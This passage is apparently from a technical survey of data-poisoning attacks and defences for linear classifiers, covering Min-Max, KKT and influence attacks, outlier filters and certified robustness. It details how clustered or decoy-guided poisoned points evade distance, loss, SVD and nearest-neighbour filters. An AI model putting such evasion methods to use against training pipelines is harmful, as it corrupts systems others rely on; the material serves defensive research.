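Small attacks on small datasets run for few rounds; adding 3% to 1,800 points takes only 54 rounds. A defender who needs only the bound can keep running steps 2 to 4 after that, since U(θ) is valid for any θ, but an attacker who wants to use the points has to stop when the budget is reached.

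### When the approximations fail

Clean training loss is a poor substitute for test loss if the classifier overfits. Steinhardt and colleagues rule out overfitting with a standard result. If no feature vector is longer than R, the two losses differ by at most roughly a constant times ρR/√n, so a small ρ or a large n keeps them close. The Dogfish dataset of dog and fish photographs has neither by default, with 2,048 features and only 1,800 training images.

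On Dogfish, Suya and colleagues found much higher error on the test images than on the clean training images. With 3% poisoned points and no filter, the best attack produced an error of 6.5% on the clean training images and 31.8% on the test images. With 0.1%, or about two points, the errors were 0.8% and 9.5%. These attackers had access to the test images. The SVM had a weak penalty, λ = 0.09, while Koh and colleagues chose λ = 1.10 for this dataset by validation, so stronger regularisation might have narrowed the difference. Even so, a defender relying on a bound on training loss would have had little warning of the high test error.

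Adding the poisoned loss overstates the harm to clean data when the classifier does not fit the poison. In the 12-point example, every clean point has a margin of exactly 1 at w = 0.5, so the SVM classifies them all correctly with zero loss. The whole 0.45 comes from misclassified poisoned points. No other attack inside the same spheres would do better, because the clean points pull the first weight up with a strength of 2 and the poison can pull it down with a strength of at most 0.3. If the radius were 10 instead of 3, 12 copies of (−8, 0) labelled +1 would move the SVM's solution to w = −1/8, which misclassifies every clean point.

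The upper bound stays valid in such cases but may be far too high. The problem is worse for the attacker, because Min-Max may use its budget on points that the learner ends up not fitting. Koh and colleagues note that this tends to happen when ε is small, and they counter it with decoy parameters, which define a harmful classifier that the chosen points must fit.

In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) have the attacker maximise the clean training loss instead of the combined loss, with labels fixed in advance and every feature between 0 and 1. They turn the learner's optimality condition into a constraint, which gives a non-convex single-level problem. With 5% poisoned points and no filter, a local solver found attacks that cut accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on a breast-cancer dataset, 13.2 on a banknote dataset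 and 26.0 on a spam dataset.

A local solver can't prove that no stronger attack exists, so Costa and colleagues also ran a global solver for up to an hour per problem. Their reformulation produced much tighter upper bounds than the standard one, but proving that an attack was the best possible remained difficult. Min-Max gets its bound with far less computation because it computes a looser quantity. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents a general method for exact certificates, which confirm that a training procedure is safe from a given class of attacks whenever it is.

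The assumption that the filter keeps all clean data holds only if its thresholds are loose enough. Steinhardt and colleagues illustrate the sphere and slab with thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each filter on its own would discard 30% of the clean points. Discarding this many may do little harm when the remaining points determine much the same boundary, but the bound does not account for the loss.

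### Image data with an oracle filter

Steinhardt and colleagues tested Min-Max against linear SVMs protected by both filters. They gave the filters the true class centres, which a real defender would not know. The attacker cannot shift the centres in this "oracle" defence, as they could with a filter fitted to the poisoned data. If an attack gets past the oracle, a practical version of the same filter is unlikely to be safe.

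The first two datasets were MNIST-1-7, with 13,007 training images of the digits 1 and 7, and Dogfish, whose features come from a neural network trained on photographs. On both, the bound on the average hinge loss stayed below 0.1 even at ε = 0.3, and the loss from the attack nearly reached that bound. Except at small ε, the SVM fitted the poisoned points almost perfectly, so almost all of the combined loss came from the clean points, the opposite of the 12-point example. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that any point that passes these filters is easy to fit without spoiling the rest of the classifier.

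A bound on the hinge loss is also a bound on the error, because every misclassified point has a loss of at least 1. The conversion is slightly weaker for logistic regression, where a misclassified point has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69. The certified maximum error at ε = 0.3 was 7% for MNIST-1-7 and 10% for Dogfish. None of the researchers' attacks raised the test error above 4% on either dataset. The researchers did not require pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, so the attacker had more freedom than a real one would.

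The certificate for MNIST-1-7 deserves more trust than the one for Dogfish because it uses seven times as many images and fewer features, so training and test loss should agree better. Both certificates require the clean data, which a defender under attack has only mixed with poisoned points. Steinhardt and colleagues offer the method for assessing a defence at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

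Min-Max did more damage than two simpler attacks tested under the same filters. The first added copies of clean points with the opposite label, provided the copies passed the filters. It was too weak, probably because a flipped copy has to lie close to the centre of the opposite class to pass the filters, and few points in well-separated data do. The second used gradient ascent to move the poisoned points towards higher test loss, but it seemed to get stuck in local optima.

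Min-Max may not outperform gradient ascent in other settings. Suya and colleagues tested the improved versions of both attacks without a filter and found that the two performed similarly in most cases.

Although Min-Max could place its points anywhere in F, on MNIST-1-7 it put most of them close to a single position on the edge of the feasible set, all with a negative label. Koh and colleagues later proved that an attacker never needs many positions. If the feasible set for each class is convex, any SVM or logistic regression model that an attacker can produce with many different poisoned points is also within reach of copies of just two, one per class. (The theorem allows fractional copies, so a real attack may only come close.)

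Under the hinge loss, each poisoned point with a margin below 1 contributes its own feature vector to the gradient, with a sign set by its label. Ten such points with the same label therefore contribute the same total as ten copies of their average. The average also has a margin below 1, and it lies in the feasible set because the set is convex.

### Text data with an oracle filter

The other two datasets were Enron, with 4,137 emails and 5,166 different words, and IMDB, with 25,000 film reviews and 89,527 words. Each feature counts how often a word occurs, so the features of a poisoned point must be whole numbers. This makes step 2 an integer problem, which is much harder to solve. Steinhardt and colleagues allowed fractional counts when computing the upper bound. This enlarges the feasible set, so the bound stays valid but may rise.

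The attack needs whole numbers. On Enron, an integer solver found approximately the worst email in each round. IMDB was too large for that, so the researchers solved the fractional problem and rounded each value up or down at random, so that 0.4 became 1 in 40% of cases. This rounding keeps each value the same on average but usually moves the point further from the class centre. To keep the rounded reviews inside the sphere, the researchers had to use a smaller radius than the filter allowed. Koh and colleagues note that the smaller radius gave the attacker fewer options and generally weakened the attack.

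Even with this handicap, the attack on IMDB raised the test error from 12% to 23% with ε = 0.03, or 750 added reviews. That increase of 11 percentage points is more than three times the share of poison, even though the filter used the true class centres. Adding reviews with flipped labels again failed, and the gradient attack does not apply to whole-number features. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute the difference from the image data to IMDB's many irrelevant words, which give the attacker plenty of sideways directions that neither filter blocks.

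On both text datasets, a large gap remained between the upper bound and the loss the attack achieved, partly because the bound allows fractional word counts and partly because the attack's integer solutions are imperfect. An attacker can definitely cause the 23% error on IMDB, but because of this gap, the true worst case could be considerably higher.

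## Does the Min-Max attack still work when suspicious training points are removed?

The oracle filter that protected MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish relied on the true class centres. A real defender has to estimate them from training data that includes the attacker's points, so the attacker can influence the filter as well as the classifier.

### Moving the class centres

In the small example dataset from the previous section, 20 positive points are at (2, 0) and 20 negative points are at (−2, 0). The sphere radius is 3 and the slab threshold is 4.

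Suppose the attacker adds 12 copies of (−1.5, 3) with label +1, which the slab would reject if it used the true centres. They make up 12 of the 32 positive points, so the estimated positive centre moves 37.5% of the way towards them, to (0.69, 1.13). The poisoned points now lie 2.88 from that centre and pass the sphere filter. The line between the two estimated centres has turned as well, and the slab score of the poisoned points is 3.77, just under the threshold. With two copies instead of 12, the centre barely moves. The poisoned points then lie 4.19 from it, and the sphere filter removes them. (An SVM could fit the 12 points by using the second feature, so the example shows only how the filter fails.)

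Steinhardt and colleagues computed attacks of this kind on real data. The attacker's search is harder than with an oracle filter, because whether one poisoned point passes depends on where the others are. Adding points with margins above 1 can help the attacker because they move the class centre, even though they have no direct effect on the SVM. For a given classifier, the best attack needs at most two positions in each class, one for points that affect the SVM directly and one for points that only move the centre. If the attacker fixes how many points go to each position, a semidefinite program (a convex problem over matrices) finds the positions. The researchers tried many random ways of dividing the poisoned points among the positions and kept the best.

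With ε = 0.3, the attack raised the SVM's error from 1% to 40% on MNIST-1-7 and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The certified maximum error for MNIST-1-7 with the oracle filter was 7%. Almost all the poisoned points were at one position, far beyond the centre of the opposite class.

Smaller budgets gave the attacker much less power over the filter. With ε up to 0.05, the highest training loss on MNIST-1-7 was 0.12, and Dogfish was also resilient. These bounds are less rigorous than the oracle ones because they come from a random search over ways to divide the budget, which can miss the worst case. Still, an attacker who controls a few percent of the data can't rely on moving the centres and has to find points that pass a nearly unchanged filter.

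### Five filters

Koh and colleagues studied that situation, with at most 3% poisoned points and five filters. Each filter gives every training point a score and removes the 5% of each class with the highest scores. The filters differ in what they measure:

- The distance filter measures how far a point lies from the centre of its labelled class, as the sphere filter does.
- The slab filter measures this distance only along the line between the two class centres.
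- The loss filter trains a classifier on all the data, poison included, and measures each point's loss under it.
- The SVD filter uses singular value decomposition to find a small set of directions that reproduces most of the data. It measures how far a point lies outside them.
- The nearest-neighbour filter measures the distance from a point to its fifth-nearest neighbour in the training data.

The filter removes 5% of each class separately, so it can miss poisoned points even when they make up only 2.9% of the data. Enron has 4,137 training emails, about 30% of them spam, so ε = 0.03 allows 124 poisoned emails. If all 124 are labeled spam, the filter removes only about 68 emails from that class. At least 56 poisoned emails survive even if the filter ranks all 124 as the most suspicious.

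The researchers tested each attack against the five filters one at a time and scored it by the lowest error it caused with any of them. This represents an attacker who doesn't know which filter the defender will use. The defender fitted every filter to the poisoned data.

### Clusters look normal

An isolated point in an unusual place looks suspicious, but a group of such points may not. Six copies of the same point each have five neighbours at distance zero, so the nearest-neighbour filter gives them the lowest possible score. The direction of a large cluster can also become one of the main directions that the SVD filter finds. Clustering helps against the loss filter too, because a classifier that fits one copy fits them all, which lowers the total training loss more than fitting a single point would. Training is therefore more likely to fit a cluster, and points that the classifier fits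 have a low loss.

The two-point theorem from the previous section shows that, for SVMs and logistic regression, spreading the poisoned points out does no more harm than clustering them at two positions. The two-position attack also never needs more points in total than the attack it replaces. The theorem requires an L2 penalty, a feasible set that does not depend on the points the attacker adds, and a convex set of permitted positions in each class (one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points).

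A simple average of the points is enough for an SVM, but logistic regression needs a weighted average because points with lower margins contribute more to the gradient. For example, take two positive points at −1 and 1 on a line, with f(x) = x. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27, so their weighted average is −0.46. A point there has a weight of 0.61, so 1.63 copies of it contribute the same total gradient as the original pair. The theorem also covers other smooth, convex losses that increase as the margin falls, provided that the ratio of the loss's second derivative to the magnitude of its first doesn't increase as the margin falls.

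Real attacks don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly. An attacker can't add a fraction of a point, so Costa and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't justify using only two positions when the number of poisoned points in each class is a fixed whole number. Merging points also changes the feasible set, though usually in the attacker's favour, since clusters look more normal. A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can avoid this by adding a little random noise to each copy.

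### Staying within the limits

The distance and slab filters are harder to evade with clusters because they depend on class averages. If the classes are equally large and all the poison at ε = 0.03 has one label, the centre of that class moves less than 6% of the way towards the poison. Koh and colleagues therefore treat these two filters as constraints. The attacker calculates the permitted region from the clean data and searches only there for harmful points.

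The attacker can also refit the filter after each round of the search and continue within the new region. On Enron, refitting raised the error by only a few percentage points, so most experiments left it out. Refitting matters more with a larger budget. On MNIST-1-7 with ε = 0.3, a gradient attack raised the error by 1.1 points without refitting and 7.5 points with it. Both are far below the 39-point rise from the semidefinite program, so a small effect from the gradient attack is weak evidence of safety at that budget.

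On text data, the attack needs an additional correction because rounding fractional word counts can push an email outside the permitted region. Suppose 100 words each have a count of 0.1. The squared length of this vector is 1, but random rounding turns about ten of the counts into 1 and raises the expected squared length to 10. Koh and colleagues therefore limit the expected squared distance after rounding, whereas the 2017 attack shrank the radius. The expected square of each count is linear between whole numbers, so a linear program can handle the limit. Its solutions also tend to be close to whole numbers before rounding. The attack then uses two or three copies of each rounded email to keep the poison clustered.

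### Why basic Min-Max fails against the loss filter

Basic Min-Max can use its budget on points that the final classifier misclassifies, as the 12-point attack in the previous section showed. Only the poisoned points had any loss in that attack, so the loss filter would rank all 12 above every clean point.

The same weakness appeared on Enron. With ε = 0.03, basic Min-Max produced an error of only 10.0% against the loss filter, even with the improved treatment of word counts. The SVM's error without poison was 2.9%.

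### Decoy parameters

Koh and colleagues fix this by first choosing a harmful classifier for the learner to end up with. Its weights, called the decoy parameters θ_decoy, should give a high error on test data but a fairly low loss on the clean training data. Otherwise, the learner could easily find a better fit.

To find candidates, the attacker takes test points that the clean classifier fits badly, reverses their labels, adds several copies of each to the clean training data and trains a classifier on the result. It learns wrong answers for those test points. The clean classifier already fits the reversed labels fairly well, so learning them shouldn't require a large sacrifice elsewhere. Leaving out the penalty,

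clean loss of the decoy ≤ clean loss of the original + (number of flipped points / n) × average loss of the original on the flipped points.

If the flipped points number 10% of the clean data and have an average loss of 0.5 under the original classifier, the decoy's clean loss is at most 0.05 higher than the original's. The researchers varied the number of copies and the cutoff for choosing test points, which gave 99 candidates for Enron. They discarded any candidate that had both a lower test error and a higher training loss than another, leaving 48. The same procedure left 18 for IMDB.

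Improved Min-Max still adds the point with the highest loss under the current classifier, but only from among points whose loss under the decoy is at most 0.25. With the hinge loss, this means that a poisoned point must have a margin of at least 0.75 under the decoy:

y θ_decoy·x ≥ 0.75.

This is one more linear constraint, so the search for the worst point is still easy. The selected points fit the decoy well and the current classifier badly, and training on them pulls the classifier towards the decoy. If the classifier gets close to the decoy, the poisoned points have a low loss and pass the loss filter. On Enron, the constraint raised the error at ε = 0.03 from 10.0% to 23.7%.

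### Two other ways to reach a harmful classifier

The influence attack is a version of Biggio's gradient attack that returns a poisoned point to the permitted region whenever a step takes it outside. Koh and colleagues strengthened it by grouping the poisoned points at two positions instead of moving each point separately, and by smoothing the corner of the hinge loss so that the gradient gives a useful direction. Without these changes, the attack never raised the error on Enron above 10%.

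The KKT attack starts from decoy parameters and solves for poisoned points that would make the learner choose them. Its name comes from the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which the solution of a constrained optimisation problem must satisfy. Here they require all the pulls on the weights to cancel out at the decoy:

G − ε₊x₊ + ε₋x₋ = 0.

G is the combined gradient of the clean points and the penalty at the decoy. The attacker places ε₊n positive copies at x₊ and ε₋n negative copies at x₋. Once the split between the classes is fixed, finding the positions that come closest to satisfying the equation is a convex problem. The researchers tried seven splits for each decoy.

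This equation also shows when a decoy cannot be reached. In the 12-point example, the clean points pull the first weight up with a strength of 2 whenever it is below 0.5. Poisoned points inside the sphere can pull it down with a strength of at most 1 per unit of ε. A decoy with a negative first weight would therefore need ε = 2, or 80 poisoned points instead of 12. *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) gives an easily computed threshold for whether poisoning can produce a given target. In the experiments by Koh and colleagues, however, aiming for an unreachable decoy with a high error sometimes did more harm than exactly reaching a decoy with a modest error.

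### Results on Enron and IMDB

The table gives the lowest test error across the five filters at ε = 0.03. All three attacks used filters fitted once to the clean data. The times are for the first attack that reached 17% error on Enron against the distance filter.

| Attack | Enron error | Time to 17% on Enron | IMDB error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 2.9% | – | 11.9% |
| Influence | 18.3% | 286 minutes | Too slow to run |
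| KKT | 22.5% | 27 seconds | 27.8% |
| Improved Min-Max | 23.7% | 28 minutes | 29.2% |

Min-Max still works against filtering on these datasets if the attacker adds the decoy constraint. On IMDB, the 2017 version raised the error to 23% against the oracle filter, and the version with the decoy constraint did more damage than that against filters a defender could build. The gap between Min-Max and KKT is too small to rank them, because the random rounding of word counts affects the results.

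KKT is faster, so an attacker can try many decoys in the time Min-Max needs for one. Like the influence attack, it also works when the attacker targets particular test items. Min-Max suits only indiscriminate attacks, but it chooses labels automatically, which helps when there are many classes. An SVM with ten classes may need poison at 90 distinct positions, too many for KKT to search every way of dividing the budget. On MNIST with all ten digits, Min-Max raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7%.

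The distance filter was essential for limiting the damage, because without it the attacker could place points arbitrarily far away. The slab filter lowered the error from the influence attack by a few points. So did the loss filter on Enron, where rounding sometimes gave a poisoned email an unexpectedly high loss. The SVD and nearest-neighbour filters added almost nothing, as expected when the poisoned points are clustered.

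Filtering worked much better on the image datasets. With ε = 0.03, the influence attack raised the error on Dogfish from 1% to 8% and had no appreciable effect on MNIST-1-7. Without the slab filter, even ε = 0.01 was enough to produce a 4% error on MNIST-1-7.

### Label flips under a filter

Koh and colleagues also adapted Alfa to add points instead of changing existing labels. The attacker could add copies of test points with reversed labels if the copies passed the distance filter. With ε = 0.03 on Enron, this raised the error by about 2 percentage points, compared with 15 to 20 for attacks that also choose the features. They conclude that when the defender uses a filter, an attacker must control the features to do much damage with few points.

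The comparison supports that conclusion but doesn't measure Alfa's full strength, because the added copies left the correct examples in place and the budget was small. The printed formula for the adapted version also has the opposite sign from the written description. If the code followed the formula, the attack would have optimized for the wrong flips.

### When the attacker is wrong about the learner

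All of these attacks require the attacker to know how the defender trains the classifier. To test how much this matters, Koh and colleagues used the Enron dataset to compute attacks against an SVM with λ = 0.09, then changed the defender's λ to values between 0.009 and 0.9.

With the distance filter in place, strengthening the penalty (increasing λ) generally raised the error from the same poisoned points. This happened even though a stronger penalty limits how much any one point can change the weights, and protects an SVM against random label flips. According to the researchers, a heavily penalised classifier can't fit both the clean and the poisoned points well, so it makes more mistakes on the clean ones. Weakening the penalty to λ = 0.009 reduced the error from the influence attack to below 10%, but Min-Max still caused an error of 22%. These attacks therefore don't seem to depend on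 overfitting, which a stronger penalty would have reduced.

The loss filter complicates this advice, because a stronger penalty could make the filter more effective. Changing λ changes the trained classifier, so some poisoned points have a higher loss than the attacker expected. However, Min-Max initially did more damage against the loss filter as λ rose above 0.09, probably because it limited the decoy loss to 0.25, which left a wider safety margin than the other attacks had.

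Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, reach a more favourable conclusion about regularisation. They attacked logistic regression and neural networks on pairs of image classes, replacing up to 35% of the training points. The defender chose the regularisation strength λ using a small trusted dataset, and the attacker took that choice into account. The chosen λ rose with the amount of poison, and regularisation reduced the damage. A fixed λ performed worse because a low value left the classifier vulnerable and a high value reduced accuracy on clean data.

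The two results are compatible, but Carnerero-Cano and colleagues warn against comparing them directly because the threat models differ. Their attacker had to keep pixel values within the valid range but did not have to pass an outlier filter. A penalty may help most when poisoned points can be extreme. A distance filter already removes such points, so a stronger penalty may mainly worsen the fit to the clean data. The trusted dataset also matters, because the defender can use it to see when a given λ leads to a high error.

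Koh and colleagues also tested a defender who trained the SVM with a single pass of stochastic gradient descent instead of training it to the optimum. In another test, the attacker assumed the hinge loss while the defender used the logistic loss. All three attacks remained effective against four of the filters, but the loss filter now reduced the damage considerably. Its scores come from the defender's own classifier, so if the attacker guesses the training method wrong, poisoned points can have a higher loss than expected. An attacker who is unsure of the method could set a stricter limit on the decoy loss, but would then have fewer positions to choose from.

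### Can a better filter stop the attack?

Koh and colleagues doubt that a more realistic model of normal data would be enough. For many distributions, including Gaussians, an attacker can substantially shift averages and other statistics with points that look plausible. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports a similar problem for models that predict a number instead of a class.

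Trusted data would give a filter a reference that the attacker can't change. One existing method adds a candidate point to a small trusted set, retrains, and rejects the point if the model changes too much. Another measures the distance from each candidate to its nearest trusted neighbours, so poisoned points can't pass just by being close to each other. It is an open question whether a small trusted set can stop a determined attacker without also removing unusual but valid data. An attacker might also get poison into the trusted set.

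A filter can also adapt how much it removes. *TraceGuard* (2026) tests this on backdoor attacks against multimodal models, using a filter that isn't given the fraction of poisoned data. In one test with 20% poisoned examples, the filter removed 20.07% of the data, including every poisoned example, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.2% to 4.0%. Removing a fixed 5% with the same ranking left the success rate at 97.6%. Adaptive removal would fix the too-small quota in the Enron example only if the ranking placed the poison near the top, and improved Min-Max selects its points to avoid a high ranking.

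## Why are some datasets much easier to poison than others?

Without a filter, an attacker who adds 3% poisoned points can raise a linear SVM's error by 32 percentage points on Enron, but the best known attacks raise it by only 2.4 points on MNIST-1-7. Suya and colleagues asked whether MNIST-1-7 is inherently hard to poison or researchers just haven't found the right attack. They ran four attacks: influence, KKT, improved Min-Max and the model-targeted attack, which steers the learner towards a chosen classifier. The four usually did similar damage on any one dataset, so the dataset mattered far more than the attack.

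### Separation, spread and reach

Suya and colleagues explain the difference with three measurements, all taken along the weight vector w of the classifier trained on clean data:

- Sep is the gap between the two classes' average values of w·x.
- SD is the spread of w·x within a class (the square root of the within-class variance, averaged over both classes).
- Size is the difference between the highest and lowest values of w·x in the feasible set.

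Rescaling w changes Sep, SD and Size by the same factor, so only their ratios matter. A high Sep/SD means the classes lie far apart relative to their spread. A low Sep/Size means a poisoned point can lie much further out than ordinary data.

The table shows results for linear SVMs with 3% poisoned points. "Trimmed Enron" is Enron without the 3% of points nearest the clean boundary, and Adult is a census dataset.

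| Dataset | Error without poison (%) | Rise in error (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST-6-9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST-4-9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| IMDB | 11.9 | 19.1 | 2.57 | 0.002 |
| Enron | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Trimmed Enron | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

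The feasible set is about four times as wide as the gap between the classes on MNIST-1-7, about 100 times as wide on Enron, and about 500 times as wide on IMDB. A pixel can't go above 1, but a poisoned email can use every word as often as any real email does. The attacks were too slow to run on IMDB, so its error figure comes from Koh and colleagues' experiments with filters, and an unfiltered attack might do more harm. Logistic regression gave the same pattern, with increases in error ranging from 1.8 points on MNIST-1-7 to 33.1 on Enron.

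A dataset's error without poison is a poor guide to its vulnerability. Trimmed Enron starts with the lowest error in the table and poisoning raises it the most, while Adult starts with the highest error and poisoning raises it a little.

The values in two rows depend on how the researchers measured them. Adult's Sep/SD counts only test points that the clean classifier gets right. Over all test points it is 1.45, close to Enron's 1.15, which would lead readers to wrongly expect a large rise. The Dogfish figure includes errors on both training and test images because of the overfitting described earlier. The test error alone would put Dogfish near Enron.

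### What the theory guarantees

The main theorem bounds the error that the best possible attack can cause. Write θ_c for the clean classifier, and L_c and L_p for the average losses on clean and poisoned points. Then

worst-case error ≤ min over θ of [L_c(θ) + ε L_p(θ)] ≤ L_c(θ_c) + ε ℓ(−Size).

Whatever points the attacker adds, the learner could keep the clean classifier θ_c. Its combined loss would then be at most its clean loss, L_c(θ_c), plus ε times its loss on the worst permitted point. That point's margin is no lower than −Size if the decision boundary crosses the feasible set. Training finds a classifier whose combined loss is at least as low, and under the hinge loss this also limits the classifier's error. Sep and SD affect this limit through L_c(θ_c), because well-separated classes have few points with low margins.

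This is the Min-Max upper bound evaluated at the clean classifier. Suya and colleagues tightened it by searching for a better θ, and got a maximum error of 20.1% for MNIST-1-7 and 34.9% for Dogfish. The attacks reached 3.6% and 8.7%. For each dataset, the true worst case lies between the attack's error and the certified maximum. The two ranges overlap, so nobody has proved that MNIST-1-7 is safer than Dogfish. The difference between Enron and MNIST-1-7 is clearer, because the attack's 34.8% error on Enron is well above the maximum for MNIST-1-7. These certificates assume that training and test loss roughly agree.

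Suya and colleagues give an exact answer for one dimension. They take two equally common Gaussian classes with the same standard deviation, allow poison anywhere between −u and u, and restrict the weight w to +1 or −1. The best attack places poison only at −u with label +1 and at u with label −1. It either reverses the sign of w or just shifts the boundary.

Suppose the class means are −2 and 2, the standard deviation is 1 and ε = 0.03. The clean error is 2.3%. When u is below about 96, the best attack raises the error only to 2.4%. Above that, w changes sign and the error jumps to 97.7%. The general bound can be extremely loose, since at u = 10 it is 71%, while the best attack reaches only 2.4%.

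A real SVM can also shrink w, which makes it easier to reverse. With balanced classes and the poison split equally between the two positions, the slope of the hinge objective at w = 0 is (ε × Size − Sep)/2. The sign of w therefore reverses once

Sep/Size < ε,

which happens here at u = 67. With ε = 0.03, both versions of Enron and IMDB fall below this threshold, and the other five datasets lie above it.

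The rule is only a guide for data with many features. Suya and colleagues protected Enron with the sphere and slab filters, which raised Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11. The best attack still increased the error from 3.2% to 28.8%. Dogfish had nearly the same Sep/Size under these filters, 0.12, but its error rose by only 4.3 points. Dogfish's Sep/SD is more than four times Enron's, which may account for the difference. Enron is also far from the Gaussian model. If its scores were Gaussian, a Sep/SD of 1.18 would imply an error of about 28%, but the clean SVM's error is 2.9%.

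### Changing one dataset at a time

A comparison of eight datasets can show only correlation, so Suya and colleagues also altered MNIST-1-7. They first let poisoned pixels range from 0 to c instead of 0 to 1, which leaves the clean data and Sep/SD unchanged. Poisoning raised the error by 2.4 points at c = 1, 7.8 at c = 5 and 15.6 at c = 10. Images with pixel values above 1 would be invalid in practice, but the experiment isolates the effect of Size.

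They then replaced points far from the boundary with copies of points near it. Sep/SD fell from 6.25 to 4.55, Sep/Size fell from 0.23 to 0.12, and the rise in error grew to 8.1 points. In the pixel experiment, error rose by only 3.6 points at a Sep/Size of 0.12, so the drop in Sep/SD probably caused most of the extra damage.

A defender can sometimes improve both Sep/SD and Sep/Size by choosing better features. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships using features from neural networks. As the networks improved, both ratios rose and the damage from poisoning fell. Each ratio had a correlation of −0.98 with the damage. When the networks' training data contained no trucks or ships, the correlations were −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size.

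Current attacks are not optimal. On Enron, several did less damage with a larger budget. An optimal attack would never do less damage with a larger budget, because the attacker could use the extra points to copy the existing mixture of clean and poisoned data, which would leave the classifier unchanged.

### Limits that no learner can beat

Learning theory instead considers how much error an attacker can force on any learner when the data distribution is the one most favourable to the attacker. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, assumes that the attacker controls each training example with probability η and can replace both its features and its label. The paper proves that no learner can guarantee an error below η/(1 − η), which is 11.1% at η = 10%.

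A simplified version of their proof needs only one rare item. Suppose two candidate rules disagree only about this item, which makes up a share e of clean data. Correctly labeled copies make up (1 − η)e of the training set. The attacker uses every corrupted example, a share η of the training set, to show the same item with the wrong label. If e = η/(1 − η), the two labels are equally common and the learner can't tell which rule is true. If it guesses wrong, its error rate is e.

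Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, study a stronger attacker, who sees the whole sample before choosing which examples to replace. The limit is then 2η, because the disputed item now makes up 2η of the data and the attacker flips the labels on half of its copies. Since this requires only label flips, the bound also covers an attacker with a label-flip budget like Alfa's. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) connects the two results by showing that a learner with error τ against malicious errors can be turned into one with error of about τ(1 − η) + η against nasty noise. With τ = η/(1 − η), this error is about 2η.

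Xiao and colleagues give η/(1 − η) for stochastic label noise and 2η for adversarial label noise. The first is a mistake, because η/(1 − η) comes from Kearns and Li's model, in which an attacker controls randomly selected examples and decides what to do with them. Kearns and Li treat random label noise separately and point out that learners can tolerate it at rates close to one half.

Such limits don't predict what will happen on a given dataset. For an attacker who adds εn points to n clean ones, η/(1 − η) equals ε, so with 3% added points the limit is 3%. The error on Enron rose by ten times that amount. In principle, a learner that made the fewest possible mistakes on the contaminated data could get close to the limit, given enough data and a perfect linear rule. But an SVM minimises the hinge loss instead, and Enron has fewer training emails than words. On MNIST-1-7, the theorem doesn't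 guarantee that an attacker can reach even 3%, because the digits may contain no rare item on which two otherwise identical rules disagree.

The 2η limit depends even more on an artificial distribution. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, notes that it requires a single "heavy" item that appears many times in the data. At η = 3%, this item must make up 6% of the dataset. A randomized learner can toss a coin for the heavy item and be wrong only half the time. Blanc proves that such learners can reach an error of about η against label flips. Against nasty noise they can reach 1.5η, or η if they know how the unlabelled data are distributed. Against malicious errors they can halve the Kearns and Li limit. Deterministic classifiers can match these rates when the data contain no heavy items.

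### Guarantees for single predictions

A loan applicant cares about the decision on their own application rather than the classifier's average error. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston et al., 2020) introduced the first certificates against poisoning that apply to individual predictions. With each prediction, the classifier gives a number of training label flips that provably could not change it.

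The idea is to flip every training label independently with a small probability q, train a classifier, repeat this over all possible noise patterns and take a majority vote. If an attacker changes a few labels, the distribution of noisy label sets moves only slightly, so a large majority survives. Let p be the winning side's share of the vote. The prediction is safe against r flips as long as

r ≤ log(1/(4p(1 − p))) / (2(1 − 2q) log((1 − q)/q)).

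With p = 0.99, this certifies four flips at q = 0.3 but none at q = 0.1. For a given majority, more noise increases the number of certified flips, but it also tends to shrink the majority.

Certifying many flips requires an almost unanimous vote. For 23 flips at q = 0.0001, the losing share must be below 10⁻¹⁸⁴ under the formula, which is impossible to establish by training classifiers on randomly sampled noise. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid sampling by using least squares, whose score for a test point is a weighted sum of the training labels. A standard inequality for sums of independent variables therefore bounds p directly.

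On Dogfish, their attacks could change more than 99% of an undefended classifier's predictions, each by flipping at most 23 of the 1,800 training labels. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified against 23 flips on 81.3% of test images. This holds even if the flips are chosen separately for each image, so an indiscriminate attacker with 23 flips can't push the error above 18.7%. Smoothing can reduce accuracy, as it did on MNIST-1-7, where accuracy fell from 99.1% to 94.5%.

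Later certificates also cover added and altered points. The methods behind them split the training data into parts, train a classifier on each and take a vote, so one poisoned point can change at most one vote. Suya and colleagues argue that these certificates are very loose for indiscriminate attacks. On all ten MNIST digits, a version with 1,200 parts guarantees nothing once 1% of the data, or 600 points, is poisoned, because 600 changed votes can overturn even a unanimous decision. Yet the strongest known indiscriminate attack, with 3% poison, only lowers an undefended neural network's accuracy from over 99% to about 90%. The certificate assumes that one bad point always ruins its part and that the attacker can choose a new set of points for every test item.

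### How many labels decide one prediction?

*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker knows only that the victim uses a linear classifier. For a chosen test point and target label, it defines r as the smallest number of training labels the attacker must change for some linear classifier to fit all the resulting labels and give the test point the target label. In one example, changing two labels among 1,404 handwritten digits is enough to let a linear classifier classify a 0 as a 4.

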